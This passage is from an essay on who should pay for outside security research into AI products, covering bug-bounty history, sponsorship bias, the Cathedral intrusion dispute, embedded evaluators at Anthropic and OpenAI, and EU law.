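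Nonprofits aren't necessarily independent either. FAR.AI, which found the hundreds of jailbreaks in closed models, also tests models before release for many leading vendors. Gleave says vendors listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Grant funding for the tests doesn't oblige vendors to act on the results.

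## Whether vendors should fund the research

The demand that vendors pay outsiders for finding flaws is older than AI products. Security researchers began a campaign for payment in 2009, when most software companies offered them little more than thanks. Their debate over it included most of the arguments made today.

### No More Free Bugs

In March 2009 the researcher Charlie Miller broke into a computer through Apple's Safari browser at a hacking contest in Canada. When an interviewer asked whether he had considered reporting the flaw to Apple, Miller said he never gave up bugs for free, because "vulnerabilities have a market value" and Apple paid its own staff to do the same job. SensePost's *Like deja-vu (all over again)* quotes the exchange and a furious reply from Ross Thomas of SophosLabs, who called Miller "breathtakingly cavalier" about the safety of other people's data.

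Miller and his colleagues Alex Sotirov and Dino Dai Zovi named the campaign No More Free Bugs. In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, Miller (2009) asked the readers of a security mailing list to stop giving their work away and to put the campaign's logo on their conference slides. He wrote that companies would never appreciate or reward the effort as long as they got it for free.

Joanna Rutkowska, another well-known researcher, saw no reason why vendors would start paying if researchers stopped reporting flaws. She also denied that researchers worked for free, since publishing good work brought recognition, which led to consulting jobs. And perhaps yet another flaw in Acrobat or QuickTime wasn't worth much to a legitimate buyer, whatever criminals paid for it.

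Miller theorized that attackers would keep searching while honest researchers kept quiet, so more attacks would succeed and vendors would suffer. He admitted that the strike might not work. Its main weakness is that users suffer before vendors do. In the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, a vendor bears only a fraction of its users' losses, so a strike has to harm users a lot to put a little pressure on the vendor. Miller thought the public would gain in the end, because paid researchers would look for more flaws and report them.

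He also suggested that the big vendors all contribute to a fund, held by an organization such as CERT, that would pay independent researchers for the flaws they reported. Rutkowska replied that this smelled of communism.

Large vendors began paying over the following years. Google launched a bounty for its Chrome browser in 2010, Microsoft followed in 2013 and Apple in 2016. Mozilla had already been paying since 2004, so the campaign may have had little to do with their decisions. Miller's prediction that money would bring more reports was about half right. Specialists responded strongly when Google raised its top awards, but most participants hardly responded.

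### The case for making vendors pay

The present-day argument for vendor funding has four premises. Vendors create the risk when they release a product, they profit from the product, they can fix it more cheaply than anyone else, and they receive free labor if they don't pay for research. Each premise is at least partly true but faces a serious objection, and some of the premises support paying for something other than outside research.

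A vendor that builds a coding agent, gives it access to customers' passwords and lets it read web pages has exposed those customers to prompt injection. Attackers do the damage, but the vendor made it possible and chose when to release the product. If the vendor had to pay for security testing, the product's price would reflect some of the cost that these attacks impose on others.

But many people who benefit from a finding never bought the product. Cymulate's research on one type of flaw informed four vendors, and it seems odd to ask one of them to pay for educating its rivals. If published findings are a public good, taxpayers are the more obvious source of money. This is a good reason to limit the vendor's share but not to eliminate it, since most of what Rehberger learned about Devin mattered mainly to Devin's customers. A vendor could pay for research on flaws in its own product while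 shared or public money paid for research that applies to the whole field, though nobody can reliably separate the two in advance. It is also unclear which vendor should pay when a product has several. If Anthropic's Claude obeys a hidden instruction while running inside Cursor, both companies helped create the risk, and each can blame the other.

The premise about profit is stronger than it looks, because a vendor can solve the free-rider problem that users can't. In the earlier example, testing cost $60,000 a year, or $3 per user. If the vendor adds 25 cents to the monthly price, it collects the whole sum and no user can avoid paying.

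But not every vendor makes a profit, and some have hardly any revenue. A $60,000 testing bill is 3% of revenue for a company that takes in $2 million a year and 0.0006% for one that takes in $10 billion. Volunteers who maintain an open-source agent tool may have no revenue. A fixed charge would help large vendors drive out small ones, and a charge in proportion to revenue avoids this. At 0.01%, the small company would owe $200 and the large one $1 million, which would cover the full cost of about 300 findings like the one in the Devin ledger. A vendor that can't afford bounties can still reply to researchers, which costs almost nothing. Cognition and Cursor left researchers waiting for months.

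The premise about cheap fixes comes from law and economics. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a fix costs the vendor $60,000, while 20,000 users would each have to spend $10 worth of time to protect themselves. Leaving the problem to users costs $200,000, so making the vendor fix it saves society $140,000. The cheapest cost avoider may instead be the users when a flaw has no fix and they can avoid most of the danger by disconnecting one account.

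However, finding flaws doesn't fix them. A vendor with a long backlog of unfixed flaws should probably spend any additional money on engineers to fix them. A vendor with good security staff and its own AI tools may also find many flaws more cheaply than outsiders would. Outsiders are worth paying when they notice what the staff overlook, as Hacktron did at OpenAI. They are also worth paying when customers need results that the vendor can't suppress, but then the vendor has to give up some control over publication.

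The remaining issue is free labor. Cognition received for free the kind of work that security firms charge for by the hour. Rutkowska's reply still has some force, because reputation does help some people's careers. In HackerOne's 2022 survey, 34% of hackers said that their expertise had helped them get a job, and 25% said that it had led to a promotion. These figures are probably too high for researchers in general, because people who saw no such benefit are less likely to stay on the platform and answer surveys. The objection that a vendor owes nothing for work it didn't order is fair when a stranger sends an unsolicited report, but less fair when the vendor has publicly invited the work and then uses it.

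Payment also attracts mass-produced reports and makes honest researchers harder to tell from extortionists, since both may hold an unpublished flaw and ask for money. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded payment. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. A jury later convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time, of obstructing a federal investigation and hiding a crime. Publishing a price list in advance reduces the risk of extortion because it leaves less to negotiate, but it would not have helped in this case, because Uber used the bounty program to hide the theft.

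### What sponsorship does to research

Uber made its payment in exchange for silence. Money can also influence research without such a deal, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were about 27% more likely to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a conclusion in its favor. They were no worse by the usual measures of quality, so the bias presumably came from other decisions, such as which rival treatment to compare against and which results to publish.

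A sponsor has less power over the outcome of a security test. Rehberger's attack, for example, either gave him control of Devin's machine or didn't. But a vendor can still choose what researchers test and what the public hears about it. Readers have little reason to doubt a vendor's paid tester who reports a flaw, but they should be more careful when that tester reports finding nothing.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the inspected company no longer chooses and pays the inspector. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), auditors working under the normal rules reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers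 assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much. Pollution auditors also have to issue a verdict on every plant, while security researchers can publish only when they find something. The result therefore applies best to routine testing, where "no problems found" is a common answer and one the vendor would like to hear.

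### Cathedral, Anthropic and OpenAI

A dispute in the fall of 2026 shows less obvious ways money can affect this work. Cathedral is a security startup whose four founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. In October its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal business systems. The flaws they used were in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and administration, not in Claude.

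Cathedral says in a draft report obtained by *The Washington Post* that the agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for every company in America. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral worked under Anthropic's program for outside researchers. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum and notified the software's suppliers.

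Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before reaching a "limited set" of other systems. Anthropic said these held business contacts and some basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A spokesperson quoted by Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. It also said that the firm had broken the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*.

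The newspaper asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of Cognition, the vendor that left Rehberger without an answer, to review the draft. According to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he judged that the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company finds it hard to control the outside software it connects to, but that Anthropic could have done better. His view supports Cathedral on the importance of the finding, but determining whether Cathedral broke the rules would require comparing both companies' records.

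On November 2, a week after the story appeared, OpenAI announced Cathedral as a partner in its next "security sprint". Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to attack its defenses. In the announcement, Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example" by working with outside firms.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI paid for the work on Anthropic or knew about it beforehand, and the two companies may have been negotiating for months. Even so, the sequence of events matters for incentives, because a firm that embarrasses one vendor can find a customer in that vendor's rival, which makes a bounty only part of what it can earn. Anthropic's accusation evidently didn't deter OpenAI. A researcher deciding how strictly to follow a bounty's rules may conclude that a dramatic result is worth more than a good record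 with the vendor.

Cathedral had other reasons to make the danger sound large. 凤凰网 reports that three federal agencies had recently hired the company and that investors had put in $160 million. Kliger had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its dispute with Anthropic. These ties don't make the finding false, but they show that researchers who are independent of the vendor can still have other interests at stake.

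The greater worry is that Cathedral will have much less reason to publish a report if it finds a weakness at OpenAI, a paying partner, than it had when it found a similar one at Anthropic. Its report about Anthropic circulated in the US government and the press.

Hacktron is now in the same position. It published details of its break-in at OpenAI in September, and on November 6 OpenAI announced a partnership with the firm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) describes a project close to Hacktron's original finding, since the team had broken in through another company's forum software. Hiring a firm that has proved its skill is sensible, and the hope of such a contract encourages others to look for flaws. But when a vendor hires one of its best critics, that critic may stop criticizing it in public.

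### Evaluators who work inside the vendor

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators into the company. They mostly study whether models are dangerous and whether the vendor keeps its safety promises, so little of their work is public security research. But the terms of their access show how much freedom to publish a vendor will grant someone who has seen its confidential information.

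In October 2026 Anthropic gave desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can make them remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money.

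METR soon used these terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on November 5, estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers move faster.

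METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which they wouldn't under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, but they still can't check the reasoning themselves. METR also wrote that month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so working in Anthropic's offices did not stop it from contradicting the company.

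A month before the arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The post also quotes METR's disclosure of connections that might require an accountant to turn down an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research center with some of them.

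The concern about ties is reasonable, but METR criticized the August report, which is some evidence that its ties don't keep it quiet. The concern about authority is harder to answer. METR can inform the public without having power over Anthropic, but it needs access to do so. If Anthropic withdrew that access, METR could do little except announce it.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organizations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. In practice the terms resemble Anthropic's. Both companies have agreed not to suppress conclusions, though they can still remove the supporting evidence. These terms give the assessors more freedom than either company gives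 participants in its jailbreak bounties.

### Six ways for a vendor to pay

Much of the disagreement about vendor funding is really about who controls the money. The table compares six arrangements as they usually work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the work | Who may publish | Who can end the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Researcher, within the vendor's scope | Researcher, often only with the vendor's permission | Vendor |
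| Contract | Vendor | Vendor, unless the contract provides otherwise | Vendor |
| Grant | Researcher proposes, vendor selects | Researcher | Vendor, when the grant runs out |
| Free access | Researcher, within agreed limits | Researcher, sometimes after redactions | Vendor, by closing the account |
| Pooled fund under separate management | Fund's managers | Researcher | Contributors, one at a time |
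| Mandatory levy | Public body | Researcher | Government |

Bounties give researchers some choice of target but no guaranteed income. Pogorelec reported that OpenAI raised its awards in November, and the company could lower them next year. Contracts provide a steady income and access that outsiders lack. Since at least 2025, OpenAI has had a contract with SpecterOps, which simulates attacks on OpenAI's internal, cloud and production systems. The public usually learns only that such tests took place.

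Grants leave the researcher free to publish, but the vendor decides which questions get money. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that in its first two years, the company's Cybersecurity Grant Program reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, some of them on prompt injection. The five priorities for the next round were mostly about using AI to defend other systems, for example by patching software, but they also included making agents more resistant to attack and protecting private training data.

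When OpenAI launched the program in 2023 with $1 million, it said it would not consider offensive security projects, so a plan to break into ChatGPT and publish the results would probably not have been funded. Applying also takes researchers as a group a lot of time. Assuming each application took 20 hours at $75 an hour, a thousand applications used $1.5 million worth of time, more than the program's original budget.

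Vendors like to give away the use of their own products, which costs them less than the list price. OpenAI's program now includes small grants of credits for its models. In November 2026 the company repeated a much larger promise, a $1 billion subsidy over six months to help defenders use its AI, according to *OpenAI与Cathedral Systems达成网络安全合作* on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. This subsidy may do a lot for security in general, but it funds the use of OpenAI's products rather than the examination of them.

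Free access for testing is more useful to a critic, but it would have covered only about a sixth of the cost in the Devin ledger, where most of the rest was the researcher's time. So it works best for people who are paid by someone else, such as academics and government staff. The American and British AI institutes test OpenAI's products this way under voluntary partnerships, and OpenAI says their work led it to fix flaws in its agents.

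A pooled fund makes a researcher less dependent on any one vendor. If four companies contribute equally and a grant holder embarrasses one of them, that company can withdraw at most a quarter of the money, whereas it could withdraw all of a direct grant. A fund can also pay for work that no single vendor wants to fund, such as a comparison of competing products or a retest of last year's fixes.

The AI Safety Fund is the closest existing match to the fund Miller proposed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 with several charities, and an independent organization, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. After Meridian closed in 2025, the vendors' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over its management, which removed much of the separation from vendors that had made the fund attractive. The fund's large grants also suit established institutions better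 than independent researchers.

Vendors can still leave a voluntary fund, and those with the worst products have the least reason to join. A mandatory levy deals with both problems. Britain introduced one for gambling companies in April 2025 to replace voluntary donations, which critics had long said threatened the independence of research on gambling harm. A fifth of the proceeds goes to research, and the companies don't choose the projects.

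A levy on AI vendors would need a legal definition of an AI vendor, a way to divide the bill between model makers and application makers, and a public body with enough expertise to spend the money well. A public body that wants to protect a national champion might be no more willing than an industry fund to support research that embarrasses vendors. The case for a levy is strongest for routine testing and cross-vendor comparisons. It is weak for ordinary product flaws, where a bounty pays the finder faster and the vendor already knows what the report is worth to it.

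### What European law already requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU bear most of the costs of dealing with a flaw after it is found, but no EU law obliges them to pay the person who finds it. Under the Act, manufacturers must test their products regularly, publish a contact address for flaw reports, and adopt and follow a coordinated disclosure policy. They must also fix flaws without delay and normally provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years.

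When attackers are already using a flaw, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. This duty starts on September 11, 2026, and most of the Act's other duties start on December 11, 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

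Of the costs that Pesoli and colleagues listed, the Act makes the vendor pay for checking reports and for preparing and releasing fixes, but it doesn't change who pays for finding flaws. Its preamble says only that manufacturers should be able to reward people who report flaws, for example through bug bounties. The Act also doesn't promise researchers immunity from lawsuits. Still, a vendor that ignored a report for seven months, as Cursor did with Mindgard's, could be breaking the law once the main duties apply.

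The Act clearly applies to a program that people install on their computers, such as Cursor, and to the remote services the program needs to work. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further in protecting researchers but covers fewer products. Model makers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to those models, including versions with fewer safeguards.

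The code also forbids legal or technical retaliation, including lawsuits and account bans, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the vendor's disclosure procedure, but the vendor can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. That limit is binding, unlike the 90-day target in OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules.

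These terms don't apply to independent researchers, though they would solve several of the problems those researchers face. The vendor selects the evaluators, and the free access is for studying large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. A freelancer who wants to know whether a coding agent leaks passwords has no right to that access. The code also lists bug bounties for public-facing services among its security measures, though a company may instead use other measures that achieve the same aim.

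Liability law may affect vendors' budgets more than either text does. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for harm that a missing security update causes. Consumers can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted personal data. Businesses can't claim under it for stolen passwords or source code, which are the losses a hijacked coding agent is most likely to cause.
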